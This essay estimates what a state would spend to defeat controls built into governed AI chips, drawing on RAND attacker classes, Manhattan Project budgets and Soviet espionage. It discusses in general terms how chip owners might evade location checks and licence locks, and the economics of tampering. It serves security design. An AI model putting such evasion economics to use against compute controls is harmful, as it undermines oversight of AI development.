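# What past state projects to acquire strategic technology imply about attackers' budgets

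## What is an attacker budget, and how can past state spending help estimate one?

An attacker budget is the most that an attacker is willing and able to spend to reach a given goal by a given date. Security engineers need to estimate this budget before they can say whether a device is secure enough, because someone with enough money, skill and time can break almost any lock, safe or chip. The estimate is fairly easy for a payment card, since thieves stop when theft is no longer profitable. It is much harder when the attacker is a government seeking a technology it thinks it cannot do without.

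The problem has become a practical one for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Some researchers and legislators want these chips to include controls on how they are used, and a state that the controls shut out may try to defeat them. Chips with strong controls are mostly still proposals, so there is little direct evidence of what a state would pay to break one. But states have made large efforts to acquire strategic technology before. The United States built an atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies stole secrets from it. The Soviet bloc copied IBM's mainframe computers, Pakistan bought centrifuge parts abroad to enrich uranium, and China has set up a series of state funds to build a chip industry. The costs of these projects, where historians can reconstruct them, give a rough idea of what governments will pay.

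### What a governed AI chip does, and why its owner might attack it

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with built-in mechanisms that report or restrict how, where or by whom it is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several mechanisms that could let a chip reliably report how much computation a training run used or which other chips it was connected to, and prove roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular way to check location, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay before the answer arrives puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

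A chip could also be built to work only with permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a security module that blocks the chip unless it finds an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a gentler scheme, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

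The simplest of these controls are close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed late in 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual US defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The stronger controls are further off. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that on-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches still need research and development.

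The likely attacker is the chip's owner. Most work on chip security protects a device's user from outsiders, but the user of a governed chip may be the adversary, and he has the device in his possession and can work on it unobserved for as long as he likes. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

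O'Gara and colleagues expect that an owner could gain significant economic or military advantages by covertly evading the controls. Smuggling shows that buyers already go to some trouble to get the hardware. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months. US prosecutors have since charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips there, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If a smuggled chip stopped working in the wrong country, the buyer would have to defeat the control or be left with a chip they couldn't use.

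Renting computing power abroad is a way around the problem, but it is becoming more restricted too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The rule applies if the data centre gives companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of processing power. As legal routes close, a way to break the chip's controls becomes more valuable.

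Tamper resistance is the degree to which a device withstands physical or electronic attempts to defeat its controls. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, and tamper-proof only if tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker. An engineer therefore can't apply either term to a chip without first specifying a budget. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the chip and a supervising processor inside a sealed enclosure, a design meant to withstand tampering even by states. Its designers need to know roughly what a state would spend.

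### The commercial rule, and where it breaks down

The other half of the comparison is the cost-to-break, which *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter 2002) defines as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. This definition leads to a common rule of thumb that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from somebody who wants money. Schechter notes in a footnote that this assumes the attacker can't spread the cost of one attack over ten or more thefts.

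That footnote matters a lot for chips because the cost-to-break for a device sold in large numbers has two parts: a one-off cost to find a method and a further cost for each device. A flaw in the software that checks licences might cost millions to find but almost nothing to use again. A physical attack, in which a technician opens the package and edits circuits with a focused ion beam, has a significant cost for every device.

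Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, put the commercial rule into a formula. They imagine a thief who uses one secret vulnerability against victim after victim, all equally attractive, until somebody notices how he gets in. In slightly simplified notation, the vulnerability is worth

E = (sL − cF) / d

where s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, c is the chance of conviction, F is the punishment expressed in money, and d is the chance that any one use exposes the vulnerability, so that the defenders fix it. Take some invented numbers. With loot of $1 million, an 80 per cent chance of success, a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million penalty and a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the vulnerability is worth $7 million. If finding it costs more than that, a rational thief stays at home. Doubling the chance of exposure halves its value, to $3.5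 million.

If the thief is a state, the penalty more or less disappears, because no court will convict a government's engineers for what they do in its own laboratory. Exposure also becomes less likely if the government keeps inspectors away from the chips. With no penalty and a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the same vulnerability is worth $80 million, even if L stays the same.

L is the term that changes most when the attacker is a state. A thief's loot is worth what buyers will pay for it. Schechter and Smith say that their model covers adversaries who avoid financial loss, whom they contrast with terrorists. States differ from both because they weigh costs, but against things that have no market price. Suppose that a restricted chip sells for $30,000 and that defeating its controls costs $40,000 a chip. A trader would give up. A government that cannot legally buy an unrestricted chip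 at any price would compare the $40,000 with the cost of developing an equivalent chip at home or going without, so the market price would hardly matter.

Ansari recognises this and applies the commercial rule only to companies and non-state groups, for whom breaking a chip should cost more than complying. For states, he asks instead that tampering leave evidence for inspectors to find. This seems right for a treaty with inspections, but it helps less where the state does not care about getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between covertly adversarial settings, in which attackers will spend substantial resources but want to stay hidden, and openly adversarial ones, in which they will spend very significant resources and do not mind being discovered. Evidence of tampering does not deter attackers in the second kind of setting, so the defence has to rely on making tampering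 expensive.

Ansari also argues that physical attacks don't scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. That may well be true, but it depends on the attacker's budget, which someone has to estimate.

### RAND's ceilings

The closest figures come from RAND, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged. The bottom three classes range from an amateur with $1,000 to a criminal syndicate with $1 million, and the top two describe states.

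| | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of operation | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions |
| People | About 100, with experience in several relevant professions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art |
| Time | A year | Years |
| Money for the specific operation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
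| What the attacker already has | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | The same kinds of state resources, with infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most.

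These budgets cover the specific operation and exclude what the state has already built. OC4's budget comes to $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would cover little if it also had to pay for the laboratories and intercept stations. RAND also designed the classes for the theft of AI models and research secrets. The 2026 report lists breaking into protected hardware as one of 44 kinds of attack, but that isn't its main subject, and modifying a warehouse full of chips is a different task from stealing a file once.

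More importantly, the ceilings are set by definition and aren't estimates of what any state has spent. They define classes of attacker in round powers of ten, which works well as a common language for discussing defences. But a designer who treats $1 billion as the most a state would pay is using a definition as a forecast, and that can decide the design. At the invented price of $40,000 a chip, an attack that needs 10,000 chips would cost $400 million, well under the OC5 ceiling, while one that needs 100,000 would cost $4 billion, well over it.

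Past projects offer a check from outside the framework. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to the Brookings study that is the standard reference on US nuclear spending. The adjusted figure is more than twenty times the OC5 ceiling. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not by itself show that the ceiling is twenty times too low.

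### Which costs to count

Programme cost is everything a state spent on a capability, including factories, materials and labour. Acquisition cost is the part spent on stealing, smuggling or buying foreign technology. The Manhattan Project built its own enormous factories, so almost none of its programme cost was acquisition cost. Even for a country that steals a design, acquisition cost may be a tiny part of the total, because the country still has to build the factories.

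RAND's OC5 budget is closer to an acquisition cost than a programme cost, because it funds an operation to obtain something. The natural historical comparison is therefore with what states paid their spies and front companies. Programme cost indicates how much the capability was worth to the state. A government that paid $20 billion to build something would presumably have paid a good deal for a reliable way to get it sooner or more cheaply. Both figures are relevant to an attacker budget, but confusing them can change an estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred.

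Even programme cost depends on what is counted. The Brookings total leaves out $76 million (in 1996 dollars) that the Army Air Forces spent to modify 46 bombers, train their crews and support the units that would drop the bomb. A bomb provides little capability without an aircraft to deliver it, so a strict definition would include this money. Including it changes the total by less than half a per cent, but in other cases the choice of what to count matters far more.

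A second distinction, between capital committed and money spent, matters for China's chip funds. When a government announces an investment fund, the headline figure is the amount shareholders have promised to contribute. The money reaches companies over several years, and some of it may never leave the fund. If the fund buys shares, it may later sell them and recover part of its money, so even the amount paid out can overstate the final cost. Committed capital is evidence of willingness to spend, which is half of what an attacker budget means. But promising money is easier than paying it, so the two amounts should be listed separately.

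The amount a state spent on a past project mostly sets a floor on what it was willing to spend. A state that spent $2 billion might have gone on to $5 billion if the work had proved harder. If spies obtained a design for very little, the low cost shows how badly its owners guarded it, and is almost no evidence of what the spies' government would have paid for a well-guarded one. A final bill can also exceed what anyone would have agreed to at the start, because governments often approve large projects in stages, on optimistic estimates, and by the time the true cost is clear they have spent too much to stop comfortably. This probably makes little difference to a designer, since an attacker who ends up spending $5 billion does the same damage whether or not they planned to.

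### Restating old money

A 1945 dollar bought much more than a dollar does now, so old costs need converting to today's dollars. There are four common methods, and the choice between them can matter as much as the original figure.

The first uses a consumer price index, which follows the cost of the things that households buy. The second uses the GDP deflator, which follows the prices of everything a country produces, including machinery, buildings and government services. The arithmetic is the same for both:

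restated cost = old cost × (price level now / price level then)

The deflator is usually the better choice for a project that bought concrete, pipes and electric motors, because households buy little of these.

The third method restates the cost as a share of the economy. It asks what fraction of a year's output the project took and then applies that fraction to a present economy:

GDP-share equivalent = old cost × (output now / output then)

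with both outputs in the money of their own time. This always gives a larger answer than the deflator if the economy has grown, and it's easy to see by how much. Output in current money is the price level multiplied by the real quantity of goods and services, so the GDP-share equivalent is the deflated cost multiplied by real growth.

The fourth method goes by labour. It either converts the old cost with an index of wages or simply counts the people.

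For example, Brookings converts the Manhattan Project's cost of $1,889,604,000 to $21,570,821,000 in 1996 dollars, multiplying it by about 11.4. It used 1944, the year of highest spending, as the base year for the whole sum because a yearly breakdown of each facility's costs apparently doesn't exist. It does not name the index it used, so the figure could come from the first method or the second.

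Multiplying the $21.6 billion by the factor by which real output has grown since 1944 gives a GDP-share equivalent. If real output has doubled, the equivalent is about $43 billion, and if it has quadrupled, about $86 billion, still in 1996 prices. Dividing $1.89 billion by American output in 1944 and multiplying by American output in the latest year gives the equivalent in today's money. The estimate should also specify whether it is a total or a yearly burden. The accounts run from 1942 to 1945, so spending averaged about $470 million a year, and the project's total as a share of one year's output is roughly four times its average yearly share.

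When a project's cost is expressed as a share of a larger total, the choice of price index doesn't affect the result. In a comment on *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013), the nuclear historian Stan Norris cites a Pentagon figure of $288 billion, in the money of the time, for the total cost of the Second World War to the United States. Brookings gives about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars. By either estimate, the bomb accounted for about 0.65% of what the country spent on the war.

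Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, starts from the same $1,889,604,000 and reports about $30 billion, a multiplier of about 15.9. His total doesn't conflict with that of Brookings, because the two use different years and different indexes. His is in 2012 dollars instead of 1996 dollars, and he used an index of production workers' pay instead of one of prices because he judged that most of the work was construction. We can't tell from the two totals alone how much of the gap comes from the later date and how much from the different index, but a rise of about 2.1 per cent a year between 1996 and 2012 would explain all of it. A figure of "$20 billion" or "$30 billion" for the Manhattan Project needs a year and an index to be usable.

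Wellerstein puts the number of people involved in the project at around 130,000, or nearly one American in a thousand in a country of about 140 million. That is 130 times the workforce of an OC5 operation. The figure is a count of people, not years worked, so it can't be converted directly into a wage bill.

### Why rubles are harder

All of these conversions assume that the original prices reflected scarcity. In a market economy, the price of steel rises when steel is scarce, so a project's spending on steel is a fair measure of what everyone else gave up. Soviet planners set prices themselves, and ministries allocated steel to factories. A project with the highest priority could take the best engineers and the scarcest materials at official prices that didn't reflect the loss to the rest of the economy, so its budget in rubles may look modest even though the real burden was severe.

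Converting Soviet spending to dollars at the official exchange rate doesn't correct for state-set prices, because the state set that rate too. A Soviet price index doesn't help either, because it averages the same official prices. A milder version of this problem occurs wherever a government supplies land, credit or electricity to a favoured industry at below-market prices.

The usual way to avoid converting currencies is to count physical quantities, such as workers, tonnes of ore or kilowatt-hours. Wellerstein cites Cameron Reed's work on the electricity records, which puts the Manhattan Project's consumption at about 0.9 per cent of national generation. One could compare this with a similar Soviet figure without converting rubles. But physical counts can hide differences within a unit, since a thousand prisoners digging foundations and a thousand metallurgists both count as a thousand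 workers.

### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Measure | Manhattan Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would the same purchases cost later? | Price index or GDP deflator | About $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars (Brookings) |
| What would the same labour cost later? | Wage index | About $30 billion in 2012 dollars (Wellerstein) |
| How heavy was the burden on the economy? | Share of GDP | $1.89 billion divided by a year's output |
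| How did it rank among the state's other priorities? | Share of a larger budget | About $6.50 of every $1,000 of war spending |
| How does it compare with a project in a planned economy? | Physical inputs | About 130,000 people and 0.9 per cent of electricity generation |

Share of GDP is usually the most informative of these measures for estimating an attacker's budget, because a richer state can bear more spending. But how much a state will spend also depends on its motive. The United States accepted this burden in the middle of a world war, and a government at peace may accept only a much smaller one.

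Prices and wages are the right basis for the cost-to-break, because an attacker has to hire specialists and buy instruments. But a general price index can still mislead. O'Gara and colleagues report that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams, two of the main tools for attacking a chip physically, are getting cheaper. Raising a ten-year-old estimate of an attack's cost with inflation may therefore adjust it in the wrong direction.

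## What did the Manhattan Project cost, and where did the money go?

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of that went to two industrial sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

The standard breakdown comes from Hewlett and Anderson (1962), in *The New World*, the first volume of the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Brookings reproduces it:

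| Site or item | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Oak Ridge, total** | | **1,188.4** | **62.9%** |
| K-25 | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | 27.1% |
| Y-12 | Uranium enrichment with electromagnets | 477.6 | 25.3% |
| Headquarters and central utilities | Shared services | 156.0 | 8.3% |
| Clinton Laboratories | Pilot plant for plutonium | 26.9 | 1.4% |
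| S-50 | Uranium enrichment by thermal diffusion | 15.7 | 0.8% |
| **Hanford** | Plutonium production | **390.1** | **20.6%** |
| **Special operating materials** | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | **103.4** | **5.5%** |
| **Los Alamos** | Bomb design | **74.1** | **3.9%** |
| **Research and development** | | **69.7** | **3.7%** |
| **Government overhead** | | **37.3** | **2.0%** |
| **Heavy water plants** | Back-up for the Hanford reactors | **26.8** | **1.4%** |
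| **Total** | | **1,889.6** | **100%** |

These figures are fairly firm for a secret wartime project. Hewlett was the commission's chief historian and worked from classified files, although by his own account commission officials could alter what he wrote. He and Anderson also printed the project's spending month by month, and Stan Norris copied the monthly figures into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). They add up to $1,910 million by the end of 1945, about 1 per cent more than the total in the site table.

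### Why the material cost so much more than the bomb

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms or more of a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In the 1940s there were two candidates, and both were extremely hard to make.

The first was uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so a factory can separate the two only by using their slight difference in weight. At K-25, pumps forced a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules get through a little faster. Each pass achieved very little, so the gas had to go through many barriers and the plant had to be enormous. At Y-12, magnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more tightly.

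The second candidate was plutonium, which barely exists in nature. The Hanford reactors made it by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists could dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium. This probably explains much of why Hanford cost $390 million while the three enrichment plants cost $1,005 million.

Most of the money probably went on buildings and equipment. Wellerstein cites Hewlett and Anderson's split between "plant" and "operations", in which plant accounts for 73 per cent of the total and 89 per cent at K-25. Hewlett and Anderson don't define the terms, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off costs. If so, the Brookings figure of $5 billion per bomb, in 1996 dollars, is misleading. Brookings divides the total cost by the four bombs produced by August 1945, but a fifth would have cost far less because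 the factories were already built.

Wellerstein argues that this is also why Germany never came close to a bomb. He thinks German scientists were not far behind in understanding the physics, but Germany never turned that knowledge into an industrial programme.

### Paying for several routes at once

When the United States committed to these factories, nobody knew which would work. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, officials pursued both the uranium and plutonium routes because each depended on expensive and unproven processes. They backed three methods of enriching uranium, and for the plutonium route they built heavy water plants in case graphite failed to control the neutrons in the Hanford reactors.

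Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* uses the project as a case study of how managers can proceed when they can't foresee what will go wrong. They can use trial and error, or they can develop several solutions side by side. Trial and error is usually cheaper but slower, and the Americans thought they were in a race with Germany.

Based on the site table, this insurance cost roughly a quarter to just over half of the project's total, depending on which route one treats as the spare. A project that pursued only plutonium could have done without K-25, Y-12, S-50 and the heavy water plants, which together cost $1,032 million, or 55 per cent of the total. One that pursued only uranium could have done without Hanford, Clinton Laboratories and the heavy water plants, which together cost $444 million, or 23 per cent.

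This calculation is crude because it ignores shared costs, such as the $156 million spent on headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge, much of which a plutonium-only project would also have saved. However, the extra routes were not only insurance, since the uranium plants supplied the Hiroshima bomb and Hanford supplied the Nagasaki one. By 1945 engineers were running the three enrichment plants as a chain, with each feeding partly enriched uranium to the next, so none was simply redundant. The only item in the table that served purely as insurance is the $27 million for heavy water, which the project never used on a large scale during the war.

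Pursuing only plutonium would have been risky, though at under $900 million it looks like a bargain in hindsight. In 1944 scientists discovered that the simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of bomb material into another, would not work with plutonium. They had to switch to implosion, a much more complicated method, and were unsure enough about it that they tested it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. If implosion had failed, a plutonium-only project would have spent its money without producing a bomb.

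Experts also couldn't reliably predict which methods would succeed. In late 1942 a review committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee believed that Ernest Lawrence, who invented the method, couldn't produce enough uranium-235 to matter militarily. The resulting plant, Y-12, cost $478 million and did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

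### From $6,000 to $2 billion

The government did not decide at the outset to spend $2 billion. It began with $6,000, which the Army and Navy had transferred by February 1940 to buy materials for experiments, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945 (copy hosted by Atomic Archive). In December 1941 the committee in charge gave Lawrence $400,000 to continue his electromagnetic work. That month Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, estimated that pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. Smyth writes that Bush wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction started.

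The first large request came in June 1942, when Bush asked President Roosevelt for about $90 million for construction and research over the following fiscal year. This was quite a good forecast of one year's spending. The monthly series shows about $77 million spent between August 1942 and June 1943, though it may miss some of the money that went through Bush's own office.

The forecast for the whole programme was much worse. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago showed that a reactor could work by achieving the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Two weeks later Bush sent Roosevelt a report that itemised about $500 million for full-scale plants, and Roosevelt approved it before the end of the month. Spending passed that amount in March 1944. Total spending reached $1,890 million by the end of 1945, nearly four times the December 1942 figure, and $2,191 million a year later.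 The growth of the "small" electromagnetic plant accounts for roughly a third of the increase to the end of 1945.

Each step followed some evidence that the bomb was feasible, but spending always ran well ahead of the evidence. When Roosevelt approved the $500 million, no route had produced more than a tiny fraction of the material needed for a bomb. In 1944, the peak year, the project spent $939 million, which was about 0.4 per cent of that year's American output of roughly $220 billion and almost half of everything the project had spent by the end of 1945. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, almost a year before there was enough material for the first bombs.

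### Hiding the money from Congress

Under the US Constitution, the government can't spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and most of Congress did not know the project existed. In the early years, it was easy to fund the project despite this. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, as saying that he received money already available to the War Department on an "as required" basis. His plans also changed too fast for a regular budget.

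By 1944 the project needed new appropriations. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, briefed the Speaker of the House and the majority and minority leaders. The three congressmen agreed that the cost was justified. They arranged to learn in advance where the War Department would put its requests in the spending bill, then told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Most of the money came through two dull-sounding accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production".

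Pry counts seven members of Congress who knew the secret, three in the House and four in the Senate. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the number at eight and reports that Congress unknowingly authorised $800 million in 1944.

The arrangement was under strain by early 1945. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), Stimson's deputy, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and secrecy. The project had 120,000 people working on it, and members were hearing from their constituents about waste and expensive housing. Harry Truman's Senate committee had already wanted to inspect Hanford, but Stimson had talked him out of pursuing his inquiry. Now Albert Engel, a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, was threatening to demand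 an investigation unless he learned more.

Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for now. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told another subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and the subcommittee raised no objection. Judging by the monthly series, that figure was about three months out of date and at least $150 million too low.

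The President, a few officials and a handful of legislators who trusted them decided to spend almost $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. The public had no chance to debate whether the money should go to more tanks or aircraft instead, so the total is weaker evidence of what the country as a whole would have agreed to pay. But it is still good evidence of what a small group deciding in secret will approve, and a government trying to acquire a secret capability will probably decide that way too.

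### What money couldn't buy

Congress never refused the project money, and its leaders seem to have struggled more with shortages of other things. Labour was one of the worst. Employment rose from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 in June 1944, when construction was near its height. The figure of 130,000 people mentioned earlier is therefore close to the peak, and many more passed through. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 from a chart in the project's own records, and estimates that it took about 485,000 people to make the wartime bombs. (Some of these may be the same people hired twice.)

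The gap between the two numbers comes mostly from turnover. In an average month, the construction workforce turned over by 20 per cent at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge. Workers who resigned from Hanford most often cited illness, and many others complained about working or living conditions. Only 2 per cent complained about wages.

Higher wages might have attracted more workers, but wartime controls limited what contractors could offer. The official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, describes other ways the District got workers. The government gave it first call on people who applied through government employment offices, and arranged for other employers to lend electricians for 90 days. When machinists and toolmakers ran short, the authorities forced firms to release them, over the protests of employers with urgent war work of their own.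 Scientists had more bargaining power, and the District sometimes paid them more than it thought justified because it couldn't succeed without them.

Materials were also short, and the government rationed them by priority. The Manhattan District's *Priorities Program* traces how the project's rating rose in steps from July 1942 until it reached AA-1 two years later. Copper was so scarce that engineers wound the Y-12 magnets with silver borrowed from the US Treasury. The Treasury got back nearly all of the more than 13,000 tonnes it lent, so the silver's value does not appear in the project's costs.

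As with Soviet budgets, then, the $1,890 million understates what the country gave up, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

Time was perhaps the tightest limit. The first test came two and a half years after Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, and construction took up much of that time. Groves repeatedly accepted waste to save time. After the test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs. This would have used the most expensive material in the world much more efficiently, but Groves refused because he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible.

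### How far the bill can be generalised

The Manhattan Project shows what a rich state at war will pay for a capability when its leaders believe that it could be decisive and that they might be losing the race to it. A Department of Energy history says that fear of a German lead made government science more urgent after the United States entered the war. Pry doubts that today's more partisan Congress could sustain such a project even if the threat were equally grave, but this matters less for a state whose leaders don't need a legislature's consent.

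The Manhattan Project's cost does not show what a state must spend to overcome controls on a technology, because Germany and Japan did almost nothing to keep the United States from the materials or knowledge it needed. The shortages came from competition with other parts of the Allied war effort, and the Allies themselves bought up uranium to deny it to others. The Americans were struggling with physics and engineering problems, such as separating uranium, that did not get harder in response to their efforts. A state that attacks a protected technology may also face an opponent who responds.

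Being first also raised the cost. The United States did not yet know whether a bomb was possible or which route to one would succeed, so it paid for several. By August 1945 everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and a second state that could also find out which methods had worked would not need to pay for as many.

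## How much did espionage save the Soviet bomb project?

Espionage probably brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a few months to two years. The spies cost almost nothing, but they saved the project much less money than one might expect, because it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and chemical plants.

### What the spies passed on, and when

The first important report came from London. In September 1941 a Soviet source there confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which summarises David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Many historians think the source was John Cairncross, a British civil servant.

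Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British bomb team, began supplying information to the Soviets the same year. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 and told them about the implosion method for plutonium bombs. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, independently reported on the same work from late 1944, so Moscow could check one account against the other. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, handed over rough sketches in 1945.

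The list may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the role of a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years. The two historians who identified him were still waiting for government files that might show what he gave away.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet research, used the intelligence reports to decide what to work on. Chernyshev (2025), of Russia's nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, recounts that Kurchatov first checked them and compared them with Soviet results. In 1943, after learning of Fermi's reactor in Chicago, he chose to concentrate on plutonium. That year he wrote that the intelligence was of "enormous, invaluable importance for our state and science".

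Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, took over the project in August 1945 and kept tight control of the stolen material. A special office translated it and did the first analysis. Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу* ("The Soviet nuclear bomb test of 29 August 1949") notes that even the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, could read only selected pages, and that Stalin trusted Beria and his intelligence officers more than he trusted the scientists.

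The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa opposed relying on foreign work, arguing that a country which followed its rivals could never catch up with them. Beria, Kurchatov and others replied that looking for an original route would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely. Stalin sided with them, and the project took the tested American bomb as its model. The historian Evgeny Artemov describes the dispute in *Слагаемые успеха советского атомного проекта* (2020) ("Components of the Soviet atomic project's success").

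Copying still involved a lot of checking, since the intelligence reports might have been mistaken or planted. Chernyshev writes that the designers detonated more than 100 tonnes of explosives in experiments for the first bomb.

### The bill for the spies and the bill for the bomb

Most of the spies acted out of conviction. In PIR Center's interview *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), Chernyshev says that Fuchs and others gave their information without payment. This is nearly true, though Fuchs confessed to accepting £100 and Greenglass testified that the courier Harry Gold gave him $500. The Soviet government offered its own scientists far more. A 1946 decree promised a million rubles to whoever led the development of an industrial method for making plutonium.

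The officers, couriers and translators must have cost more than the agents, though nobody seems to have published a total. If 100 such staff had worked full-time for eight years at $5,000 a year each, they would have cost $4 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

The cost of the Soviet programme is much harder to establish than that of the American one. Artemov writes that only very general data exist, partly because the project had no budget in the normal sense. In *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте* (2019) ("Mobilisation and competition in the Soviet atomic project"), he explains that builders could start work without approved designs or cost estimates. Officials told the finance ministry how much money to set aside.

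| Measure | Figure | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Soviet capital investment, 1946–50 (Artemov) | 3 per cent | The project's own sites, but not investment in its suppliers |
| Planned investment, 1950–54 (Artemov) | 20 billion rubles, later 27 billion | Expansion after the first test; actual spending was higher still |
| Builders of the first plutonium plant (Chernyshev) | 45,000 people | One site, in the Urals |
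| Staff of the atomic directorates, early 1950s (Artemov) | 145,000 people | Plants, mines and laboratories directly under the project |
| Uranium workers in Eastern Europe, early 1950s (Artemov) | 190,000 people | Mines and ore-processing plants in four countries |
| The interior ministry's construction arm, early 1950s (Artemov) | 260,000 people | Prisoners, soldiers and hired workers, mostly former prisoners |

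These figures allow a very rough estimate in rubles. Artemov puts the project's share of Soviet investment at 4 per cent in 1951–55. If 27 billion rubles was about 4 per cent of five years' investment, then 3 per cent of an equally large total would be about 20 billion. The figure for 1946–50 is probably lower, because total investment was smaller while the country was still rebuilding. But it must have been at least several billion, because the gaseous diffusion plant alone cost "billions". Both estimates leave out most running costs, and the period includes 16 months after the test.

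The ruble figures also leave out much of the burden. Prisoners and other forced labourers at first made up more than half of the construction workforce, and many of the miners in Eastern Europe were prisoners of war, deportees or political convicts. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, in The Moscow Times, quotes CIA documents that put 60,000 convicts and 25,000 captured former soldiers at the plutonium site, though at least some of that count dates from 1956. Hundreds of people at the plant received very high doses of radiation. The project also took resources from other industries. In September 1948 its leaders decided to take over a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk without first telling the responsible ministry, which had already spent 60 million rubles on it.

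Artemov cites estimates that the first Soviet bomb cost about as much as the first American one. He calls them very approximate and doesn't explain how they convert rubles into dollars, so they deserve little weight on their own. The manpower figures at least don't suggest that the Soviet project was cheaper. The last three groups in the table add up to 595,000 people, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The comparison is unfair in two ways, because the Soviet programme had grown by the early 1950s and the American figure leaves out the miners in the Congo. Without the East European miners the Soviet total is still 405,000. (Chernyshev gives only 63,208 people for 1951, presumably on a much narrower definition.)

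A copying ratio is the copier's cost divided by the originator's cost for a comparable result. On this evidence the Soviet ratio was somewhere around one.

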